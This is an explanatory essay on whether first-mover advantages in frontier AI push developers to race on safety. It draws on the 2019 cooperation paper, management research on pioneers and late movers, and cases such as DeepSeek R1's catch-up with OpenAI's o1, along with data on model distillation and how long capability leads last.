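# First-mover advantage in frontier AI and the incentive to race on safety

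## The claim, and what being first means in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and each tries to release its next system before the others do. Each also has to decide how long to test that system, how much to spend on making it safe, and how bad a test result has to be before it holds back the release. This caution takes time, so how much of it a developer can justify depends partly on what the developer gains by releasing first.

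Economists call that gain a first-mover advantage, meaning the extra profit or power a company gets by arriving first rather than second with an equally good product. Arriving later has its own benefits, such as cheaper research or better information, which are called late-mover advantages. A common worry about AI is that the first-mover advantage is huge and that developers will cut corners on safety to get it. But if being first in AI is not worth very much, developers have less reason to cut corners.

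### The argument of 2019

The reversed version appears in a short passage of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI. They define responsible development to include testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails. Their argument starts with the money and time this takes, which a developer could instead spend on building a less constrained system sooner. A cautious developer therefore gives up the most when being first brings the greatest benefit, and being first can bring a benefit even when nobody has shown the first system to be safe.

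Being first in frontier AI might be profitable for the usual reasons. A company that patents its invention or keeps it secret can go on selling the better product while customers get used to it and find it costly to switch. It can also get scarce hardware, data and researchers first.

Competition then makes things worse. Suppose one developer trims its safety work to speed up. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to trim too. If they all do it, they end up in roughly the positions they started from, with riskier systems. This is a race to the bottom on safety: an outcome in which competing developers all take more risk than they would jointly choose. (The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a looser definition, a competitive scenario in which companies or states put rapid development ahead of safety. The 2019 version also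 requires that the racers themselves would prefer to have coordinated.)

Askell and colleagues point out that first-mover advantages do not always exist. They say that late movers can free-ride on the front-runner's research, know more about the market, face more settled regulation, and have more flexible assets and structures. They also cite management research to support the claim that late movers often do better overall. They conclude that a race to the bottom is less likely if the first-mover advantage in AI is weak or absent, "since speed is of lower value".

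They don't say whether the first-mover advantage is in fact weak, and they make no prediction. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which that advantage is at least moderate. They mention the hopeful inference only as an aside and don't test it.

### Three premises

To get from that aside to the conclusion that frontier developers will not race much on safety, one needs three premises:

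1. Developers give up safety for speed according to what speed earns them.
2. Late-mover advantages keep the reward for being first small in frontier AI.
3. When that reward is small, speed earns little.

Askell and colleagues leave the claim about late movers open. They do rely on the other two, and someone could reasonably doubt either.

Companies would not trade safety for speed if safety work paid for itself, which it sometimes does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition can produce too much safety research or too little, depending on what that research returns compared with other research. Safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality, and for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should push companies to spend quite a lot on prevention. The article limits its criticism to frontier companies' neglect of forward-looking research on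 rare catastrophes. To explain the trade of safety for speed, Askell and colleagues need to assume only that a dollar of safety work adds less to speed than a dollar spent elsewhere.

The same premise would also fail if developers set their level of caution by law or by conviction. Askell and colleagues deliberately treat companies as pure profit-seekers, as a kind of worst case, and say they don't find this picture plausible. But conviction can also make developers hurry. The insurance article describes the people running the race as basically rational actors who believe that winning it amounts to deciding the fate of humanity. Someone who believes that will hurry whatever the true reward is, because developers can act only on what they think speed will earn them.

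The premise about late movers fails if the first mover's early gains in chips, staff and loyal customers outweigh what the late mover saves. It fails by a wider margin if a sudden leap makes one developer's new system worth years of everyone else's earlier progress. Askell and colleagues consider such a leap possible, and add that a first-mover advantage does not require one.

The remaining step, from a small reward for being first to a small reward for speed, does not follow automatically, because speed can bring benefits other than first place. Money is worth more the sooner it arrives, even to a developer with no rivals. A developer may also have to move fast just to stay in contention.

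### First at what?

Being first in frontier AI can mean being first at any of at least four steps: inventing a method, reaching a capability, releasing a product, and reaching mass use. In the history of chatbots, a different organisation has a good claim to have been first at each.

Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal published the attention mechanism in 2014. It lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter for each piece of output, and modern language models rest on it. Google had a system that could hold an open-ended conversation, called Meena, by January 2020, and kept it from the public. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the open web in the United States in August 2022, ahead of both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and hundreds of millions of people went on to use it. (One can quibble with some of these. Cruder public chatbots had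 existed for decades, and Google's researchers turned attention into the transformer, the design that everyone now uses.)

So we can't say whether the first mover wins in AI without specifying which step it was first to take. The *International AI Safety Report* defines first-mover advantage as the benefit of being first to establish a significant market position. The step closest to this is mass use, so by that definition the other three organisations in the chatbot story were not first movers.

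The gap between having a capability and releasing it matters most for safety, because much of the testing happens then. A developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer does, and the gap can make release dates a misleading measure of it. A developer that holds a finished system back for six months of tests looks six months slower than it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in a model of two competing firms and finds that the longer capabilities stay hidden before deployment, the harder it is for the firms to sustain mutual restraint, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

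### Reward, lead, catch-up cost and prize

People often confuse four quantities. The first-mover advantage is the reward for arriving first, a difference between two profits. The lead is a length of time. The catch-up cost is what a late mover must spend to match the first mover's system. The prize is the total available to all competitors combined.

One can exist without the other. In each of the two invented cases below, two developers end up with equally good systems. Profits are totals over the life of the system, after all costs, including the cost of catching up.

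| | Short lead, large reward | Long lead, small reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 month | 18 months |
| Catch-up cost | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| First mover's profit | $10 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Late mover's profit | $4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Reward for arriving first | $6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total prize | $14 billion | $14 billion |

In the case with the short lead, the large corporate customers might all choose a supplier during that one month and sign long contracts, so the rival would gain little from catching up, even though doing so is quick and cheap. In the case with the long lead, perhaps few customers have a use for the system until the rival arrives, and those few switch freely, so the first mover earns almost nothing extra from its year and a half alone.

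If the front-runner with the one-month lead adds six weeks of safety testing and its rival doesn't slow down, it falls to second place and loses $6 billion. With the eighteen-month lead, the same testing leaves it first by more than sixteen months, and even losing first place would cost it only $0.2 billion. The pressure to race is therefore greater with the shorter lead, the opposite of what one would conclude by assuming that a longer lead is worth more.

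The total prize is the same in both columns, and that is deliberate. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people try when pay depends on rank. With two equal contestants, a prize W₁ for the winner and a prize W₂ for the loser, each one invests up to the point where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the gap between the prizes multiplied by g(0), which measures how much a little more effort improves the odds of winning when the two developers are level. The more luck there is in the contest, the smaller g(0) is and the less a given gap motivates either developer. The sum W₁ + W₂ does not appear in the formula, so adding $50 billion to both developers' profits in either column would give neither more reason to hurry, though more companies would want to enter. Gilbert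 (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, also expresses the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests and what it earns if it does not.

A larger prize adds to the pressure to race only if it also widens the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second. That may well happen, for example if the winner takes a fixed share of the total value. But the popular argument that developers must be racing because AI will be worth trillions fails without separate evidence that the gap grows too.

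### A race with no finishing line

All of this treats the race as a single contest that ends when someone wins. The economics paper *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models such a contest between two players, in which the first to reach the finishing line takes an indivisible prize. Frontier AI might have a finishing line if one system got so far ahead that its owner could shut out everyone else. Askell and colleagues call the case for this speculative. They suggest that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, a contest to stay ahead with no finishing line. In that kind of race, a developer could come first with one model and a rival with the next, without anyone winning a final prize.

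In a perpetual race, the pressure to invest depends on how close the rivals are, but theory and experiment disagree about how. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, and finds that competition is generally not fiercest when they are level. Firms invest when they are far enough ahead to make their lead last, and also when they are behind and in danger of falling out of reach. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment on such races. Subjects invested most when the rivals were close, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with an entrenched lead.

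Askell and colleagues rely on the experimental work when they remark that a front-runner with a wide lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. That seems plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Breitmoser and colleagues report that small changes to the parameters reverse the theory's predictions, and their subjects chose how much to invest in research but made no decisions about safety. In Hörner's model, meanwhile, the leader speeds up to turn a good lead into a durable one.

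A perpetual race also weakens the inference that speed has little value if the reward for being first is small. The reward for being first with any single model may be modest, but if falling behind on one model makes it harder to compete on the next, a developer still has a reason to hurry every time.

### What racing on safety looks like

Nobody can observe a developer's motives, so evidence that it is racing has to come from what it does. Four reasonably concrete signs are shorter testing, earlier release than planned, a smaller share of compute (the chips and power used for AI work) going to safety research, and looser safety thresholds for release.

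Testing time is the easiest to compare. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers days to evaluate its new models. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for the o3 model, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter. Both summaries rely on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source. The people quoted described the shorter testing as less thorough and short of resources, which fits racing better than a gain in efficiency.

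The share of effort that goes to safety is much harder to see. A commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that published papers are not enough to determine it, because developers publish so little of their work on frontier models. A developer could halve its safety share without any change in its list of publications.

Even with perfect data, these signs would not separate going fast from taking less care at a given speed. A developer that doubles its spending on both research and safety goes faster with the same care per step, while one that skips its tests and then delays releasing the model for months takes less care without going any faster. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarised the 2019 paper, called only for more care. Under its account, developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions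 and may still compete as hard as they like.

Whether care is enough depends on how much of the danger comes from speed itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two by fixing safety research at 5 percent of compute and letting three developers choose only how fast to go. Each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality, falls on others. In his illustrative scenario, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Forcing them all to raise the safety share to 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. Leaving the share at 5 percent and slowing everyone to the 69-month pace they would jointly choose lowers it to 4.1 percent.

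Those percentages follow from inputs that Gan assumed, including the 75 percent, so they should not be read as forecasts. They do illustrate that a developer could pass every test of care and still be racing in the sense that matters most for risk.

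## First movers and late movers in other industries

Askell and colleagues took their reasons why being first might be an advantage from *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), in which the economist Marvin Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery reviewed earlier research. Business schools and consultants at the time generally told companies to get to market first. Lieberman and Montgomery asked how entering a market early could make a company more profitable, and whether anyone had shown that it did.

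### How arriving early can pay

They described three ways a first mover can gain an advantage. It can gain technological leadership, because it learns with practice to make the product better and more cheaply or because it wins a race for a patent. It can buy up scarce assets, such as good locations or raw materials, before its rivals need them. And its customers may face switching costs. Once a business has trained its staff on one supplier's product and bought software to go with it, a rival's product has to be considerably better to justify switching.

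Lieberman and Montgomery also list four disadvantages of moving first, which Golder and Tellis later restated in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's work, the technology can change, what customers want can change, and an established company can be slow to adapt (incumbent inertia). In soft drinks, for example, the favourite flavour has gone from lemon to ginger ale to cola since the mid-1800s, and each change brought new market leaders.

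Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, reviewed the research published since and revised their account. They added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. They found no support for their earlier guess that pioneers might simply be stronger companies. A study of 171 market entrants had shown that pioneers and followers had different skills but were about equally good overall. Companies with strong marketing, for instance, tended to follow. This makes the effect of timing hard to measure, because differences in results may come from differences in skills.

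They also became more doubtful that securing scarce assets early gives a first mover an advantage. An early entrant has to buy before anyone knows what the market will need, so it may buy the wrong things. It can hire the best people first, but they can leave. The risk of losing people matters for AI because Askell and colleagues list research talent among the things a first mover could secure early.

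Lieberman and Montgomery concluded that the first-mover advantage varies greatly in size between products and fades with time, though it lasts longer when rivals take longer to enter the market. Price and advertising matter more than order of entry, so a late mover with enough money can often catch up.

### Why the early studies favoured pioneers

The first measurements had looked much better for pioneers. Most of them used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which businesses reported on themselves. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used it to compare 371 consumer-goods businesses and found that pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent. Urban and colleagues (1986) used a separate database of brands. They estimated that the second brand to enter a market gets 71 percent as much share as the first, and the third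 brand 58 percent. With three brands in the market, the pioneer's share would then be

1 / (1 + 0.71 + 0.58) ≈ 44 percent

Golder and Tellis distrusted both databases because they contained only surviving businesses and relied on one person in each company to know when it had entered the market. In PIMS, businesses also reported only whether they were "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent said they were, sometimes several in the same market.

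Golder and Tellis looked for the true first sellers in old publications. They used 450 articles and 125 books, preferably written close to the events, to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Such sources can name an unexpected pioneer. In the 1960s, one financial magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "pioneer in restaurant franchising".

In the 36 categories with good enough records, 47 percent of the first sellers had failed, meaning that their brand no longer sold in the category. Only 11 percent still led their market. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years. The table compares Robinson and Fornell's figure, in the top row, with Golder and Tellis's.

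| Businesses counted | Average market share |
|---|---|
| Self-described pioneers in consumer goods | 29% |
| First sellers, including those that failed | 10% |
| First sellers that survived | 19% |
| Early leaders | 28% |

Survivor bias explains about half the gap. Counting only the 53 percent of pioneers that survived gives an average market share of 19 percent. Including the failed pioneers, whose share is zero, lowers the average to about 10 percent.

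The loose definition of a pioneer probably explains most of the rest. Golder and Tellis define an early leader as the company with the largest market share when the market first starts to grow quickly. These companies entered an average of 13 years after the first seller, yet their share is almost exactly what the older studies reported for pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspect that the surveys recorded early leaders as pioneers. Urban and colleagues, for example, counted Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

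Lieberman and Montgomery were not fully persuaded by Golder and Tellis, objecting that whether a company counts as a pioneer depends on how broadly its category is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, behind 3M's Thermofax, but the Thermofax needed coated paper, and one could equally say that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, and argue that if categories are defined narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own subcategory and no evidence could count against a pioneer advantage. The same dispute could arise over ChatGPT, which was a late chatbot but an early general-purpose assistant.

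### Do late movers do better?

Golder and Tellis suggest that companies consider letting others pioneer and entering once they know more. Their data don't really support that advice. Only 8 percent of early leaders failed, but by definition these companies had already beaten everyone else during the market's first growth. Because the group excludes later entrants that never led, its failure rate again reflects survivor bias, this time in favor of followers, and tells us little about a company deciding whether to wait.

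Comparing pioneers with followers properly would require the failure rate of all followers, which Golder and Tellis don't report. Their sample does allow a rough check. It has about ten brands per category, so if order of entry made no difference, each brand would have about a one-in-ten chance of ending up as the leader. In their sample, 11 percent of pioneers still led, which is close to that. Among the 17 recent consumer categories, which they had not picked for famous pioneers or lasting leaders, only one pioneer still led. That may be worse than chance, but 17 cases are too few to tell. On these numbers, late movers usually win mainly because there are many of them and only one first mover.

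A broader check comes from VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), whose meta-analysis Lieberman and Montgomery describe. It covered 90 tests for first-mover advantage from 22 studies and asked whether four questionable methods made a favourable result more likely:

- measuring success by market share
- picking industries where pioneers were likely to do well
- ignoring differences in the companies' abilities
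- leaving out companies that had failed

A test that used none of these four methods had an 8 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 99 percent for a test that used all four. Surprisingly, leaving out the failures had no significant effect of its own.

VanderWerf and Mahon's result is compatible with Golder and Tellis's, though the two seem to conflict. Golder and Tellis showed that leaving out failures raises pioneers' average market share. VanderWerf and Mahon counted how often researchers found pioneers ahead of followers. Since followers fail too, leaving out failures may raise both groups' averages, and so might not widen pioneers' lead.

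Some other careful studies went against pioneers, but Murthi and colleagues (1996) followed 236 business units for three years and still found that pioneers had an advantage in market share after accounting for managers' skill.

### Share and profit

Market share is a poor measure of what a company gains by being first, because a company can pay too much for it. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, looked at profit instead and found that being first to market lowered long-run profit on average, for both consumer and industrial goods. Pioneers did have the advantage with customers that earlier studies had reported, but their higher costs outweighed it.

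This is probably the strongest evidence for the hopeful side of the 2019 argument, but it is weaker than it looks because the losses come late. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reports that the same research found pioneers to be more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of profit in year 13 is worth 29 cents today. A developer deciding whether to cut a month of testing will care mostly about the early years, when the pioneer is ahead.

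The data also came from PIMS, which covers only surviving businesses and relies on them to say whether they were pioneers. Including failed pioneers would make the early years look worse.

### When pioneers keep their position

By the 2000s, researchers were largely asking when first movers win rather than whether they do. In 2005, the management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla complained that for every study that found first-mover advantages, another found none. They proposed that the advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows.

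Pioneers are most likely to keep their position when the technology changes slowly and the market grows slowly. If the technology changes slowly, the pioneer's product stays good enough to sell and its experience in making it stays useful, whereas rapid change lets a late mover skip the pioneer's version and start with something better. A slowly growing market gives the pioneer time to build capacity and serve new kinds of customers as they appear, while a fast-growing one creates more demand than the pioneer can meet and leaves room for competitors. When both the technology and the market move quickly, a pioneer may do well for a while but is unlikely to stay in front.

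Frontier AI clearly belongs with the cases where the technology changes quickly and the market grows quickly. Developers replace their best models several times a year, so a leading model can become ordinary within months, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in a few years. On this scheme, no developer should expect a lasting advantage from any one model.

A study of European mobile phone companies supports the technology half of the scheme. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) reports that the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but lost both advantages when third-generation networks arrived.

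A new generation of technology helps newcomers only if it makes the leader's existing advantages less useful. Lieberman and Montgomery give an example of each outcome. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, then failed when personal computers replaced minicomputers. Samsung was first to market with one generation of memory chips after another. Early in each generation it had most of the market and little price competition, and it used the high profits from that period to reach the next generation first.

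Frontier AI looks to me more like memory chips than minicomputers, at least so far. A developer's data centres, staff, data and customers mostly remain useful when it trains its next model. If so, fast technical change would shorten each lead, but a lead would still have value because its profit could pay for the next one. *Swift and Smart* (Franco, Sarkar and colleagues, 2009) makes the related point that, in high-technology industries with several product generations, one has to judge the effect of pioneering together with the company's technological capability.

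### The two works behind the 2019 claim

Askell and colleagues cite two works for the view that late-mover advantages often outweigh first-mover advantages. One is by Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski, whose argument is best known from their book *Fast Second*. They advise large companies to let others experiment and create radically new markets, then enter just before a dominant design emerges. A dominant design is the version of the product that the whole industry adopts. By entering at that point, a large company can help settle the design and use its size to reach the mass market.

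Markides and Geroski's examples of successful fast seconds include Microsoft, Canon, Heinz and Amazon. Lieberman and Montgomery list Amazon as a successful pioneer, so the classification depends heavily on definitions. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online a few years before Amazon, which supports Markides and Geroski's classification. A list of successful followers also doesn't show how many followers failed.

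A fast second must still be ready when the dominant design emerges, and a company that spends too long on tests could miss that moment. A 2015 study by Suarez and two colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, similarly found that entering during a certain window of opportunity is a more reliable source of advantage than going first. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid entering too early, but they still have to enter before the window closes.

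The other work is a computer model by Querbes and Frenken (2017), in which users want a product to do more over time. The parts of the product affect one another, so adding a new function tends to worsen something the product already does well. The first mover has tuned its design to what users wanted at the start, and it faces this trade-off every time they want something new. A late mover starts when more of the users' needs are known, so it can look for a design that serves them all, and it usually ends up with the better product. This advantage is more likely when the technology is more complex.

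Something like this happens in real markets. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, describe how Maxwell House pioneered freeze-dried coffee with Maxim, but Nestlé overtook it with Taster's Choice after finding a better position in the market. It is less clear that the model fits frontier AI. In that model, the first mover suffers because it is stuck with an old design, whereas an AI developer can change a great deal each time it trains a new system.

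Markides and Geroski offer advice backed by cases, and Querbes and Frenken show that late movers can win under certain assumptions, but neither work measures how often late movers win. It is still fair to say they often do, given the findings by Golder and Tellis and by Boulding and Christen. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Lieberman now says "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although he considers the problem of counting failed pioneers unsolved. None of this shows that a typical company would gain by waiting. Lieberman recommends fast following to giant companies, but he thinks a small startup has little choice except to pioneer a market or niche, and that being a late follower is probably not a good goal for anyone.

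### What carries over to frontier AI

The biggest difference from frontier AI is the time between movers. In Golder and Tellis's sample, early leaders arrived five years after the pioneer even in the postwar categories, and the companies that led at the time of the study had arrived 11 years after the pioneer. Those followers could watch a market develop before entering it. An AI developer that releases its model three months after a rival can learn much less from the rival's customers, though it may still learn a lot from the rival's research.

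The studies also compare companies that enter a new market once, whereas frontier AI companies may race to be first again and again. The low survival rate among pioneers in dishwashers and diapers is therefore weak evidence about the value of moving first or later for a company that will soon have another chance to do either.

The studies also do not measure the first-mover advantage that matters for racing, because they compare different companies with different products and skills. In a 2023 article mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, Makadok and Cirik suggest that researchers also compare a pioneer with what its own business would have looked like if it had not pioneered. That is the right comparison for AI too, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the pioneer had not pioneered.

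The finding that later entrants won by spending heavily probably does carry over to AI. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to spotting a mass market and committing large resources to it. For an AI developer, this would mean building data centres and hiring quickly, so the finding gives little reason to slow down. They also explain why a company might sensibly rush even though most pioneers never dominate their markets. The rare win may be large enough to make up for the poor odds, and every pioneer has the market to itself for a while.

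Lieberman and Montgomery recall that during the dot-com boom of the 1990s, internet companies and their investors raced to be first without asking what would make an early position profitable or how long it would last. They raced because they believed going first would help them, although it did not help most of them.

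## Free-riding on the front-runner's research

Askell and colleagues list free-riding on the front-runner's research first among the late-mover advantages. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that one company produces and others can use without paying its full cost. Large spillovers make catching up less expensive and shorten the front-runner's lead, and either effect could shrink the reward for arriving first.

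### What imitation costs in other industries

The economists Edwin Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner made the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981, using data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies on 48 new products. For each product, they compared the innovator's spending with what a rival needed to spend to match the product legally, from applied research through to the factory and the marketing launch. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating company estimated a rival's costs for each of the other 14.

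Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, 65 percent as much as innovation and took 70 percent as long. The cost varied widely, and for about half the products it was either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the cost of innovation. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent described.

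The 70 percent does not measure the length of the lead, because Mansfield counted the imitator's time from the start of its own research. Suppose a product takes its inventor 20 months and an imitator 14. An imitator that starts when the product launches arrives 14 months late. One that hears about the project and starts halfway through arrives only four months late, if it can learn as much from rumours as from the finished product, which is doubtful. So a late mover that wants a short gap has to start work before the first mover has finished.

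Patents gave innovators little protection against imitation. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The typical patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, and by about 30 percent in prescription drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper because the innovator would have had to publish its secrets.

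### How knowledge gets out of an AI company

Publication is the oldest way for AI companies to benefit from a leader's research. Google's researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper that anyone could read, and OpenAI, then a small company, used the design to overtake Google in generative AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this case to argue that AI knowledge spreads so easily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

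Researchers also take what they know to their next job. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for the French developer Mistral. But it adds that people also move in the other direction, and that the richest developers can pay the most. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The front-runners may therefore gain more knowledge by hiring researchers than they lose when researchers leave.

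Some developers give away the model itself by releasing open weights, meaning that they publish the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can then download it, run it and train it further. This benefits both followers and leaders. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama, and Meta later reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek achieved its results.

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to let customers use the model, and this makes distillation possible. A rival sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, though Epoch calls the evidence patchy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven across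 skills, with the biggest jumps in areas where the follower has not yet built its own training process.

Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, the harder of which is AIME. Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at any one time.

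| Model | Size | AIME | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |

The medium student model scores almost as high as its teacher on MATH but 24 points lower on AIME. Results from MATH alone, the easier test, would make copying look far more successful than it was.

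Finally, a rival can learn from the front-runner that something is possible. Before a breakthrough, a company has to divide its researchers among many ideas that may fail. Afterwards it can put them on the one that works, even if it knows few of the details. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a competing system within seven months. The team's system scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

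Secrecy can't close this last route unless the developer also hides the product.

### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of rapid catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It was the first reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built the model. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights.

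Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 mattered to DeepSeek mainly because it proved at scale what researchers had long suspected, that giving a model more time to compute its answer would make it more capable. That seems right, but it is hard to know how much sooner R1 arrived because of o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every major developer was already publishing work on the idea by mid-2024, so DeepSeek may have been well on its way to R1.

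DeepSeek built R1 from its own model, V3, without o1's weights or OpenAI's computers. Epoch AI credits it with original methods, including a training algorithm called GRPO. It is less clear whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs. V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, so text from ChatGPT evidently got into its training data, but a developer can pick up such text by accident from the open web. American security agencies have since dated DeepSeek's distillation activity to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The timing fits R1, but it does not establish that R1 learned to reason from o1.

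R1 was also worse than o1, scoring 12 points lower on the mix of tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for this period. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved the frontier again. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found, using a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, that the original R1 had not fully caught up.

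DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and matched o1 about eight months after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was probably longer than these figures suggest. A better-equipped rival may have needed much less time. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement.

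### What a late mover saves without copying

Even a late mover that copies nothing pays less, because everyone's methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it improves by a factor of r each year, a training run that costs C₀ today will cost this much t months from now:

C(t) = C₀ · r^(−t/12)

Suppose the first mover spends $1 billion. The table shows what a late mover would pay for an equally capable model if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 or 6 each year and the price of compute stays the same.

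| Months later | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $690 million | $550 million |
| 8 | $480 million | $300 million |
| 12 | $330 million | $170 million |

After four months, the late mover pays 55 to 69 percent of the original price, close to the 65 percent that Mansfield found for imitation. A low catch-up cost is therefore poor evidence of copying.

These rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the true ones precisely. The rate depends on which ability one measures and at what scale, since some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. Progress also comes in jumps. At 2 times a year, the price after four months would be $790 million, and at 10 times a year it would be $460 million. General progress is also hard to separate from copying, because it consists partly of ideas that leaked from the front-runner.

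Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a speculative guess. At the same rates, general progress over 4.3 months would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. The remaining factor of roughly 5 to 7 could come from copying, DeepSeek's own ideas, R1 being a weaker model, or a bad guess about o1.

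The first mover gets the discount too, which also limits it as a late-mover advantage. By the time a rival can match the old model for $690 million, the first mover can use the same improved methods when it spends its next billion.

### How long leads last

Leads among the top developers are now short. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

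That statistic exaggerates how much changes when a new company takes the lead. In Epoch AI's scores for the first half of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are within about half a point of one another, and each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide. The three companies were roughly level, and whichever had released a model most recently tended to be slightly ahead, so none had much of a lead in general ability.

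Models with open weights are further behind, and estimates of the gap vary with the tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months. This method favors open models, because it counts one as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 percent of the statistical resamplings. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher, the average gap is six months.

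*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 tests, found that whether the questions are public makes a large difference to the results. When questions are public, developers can more easily train on them, or on very similar ones, and raise their score without improving the model.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count | Epoch AI |
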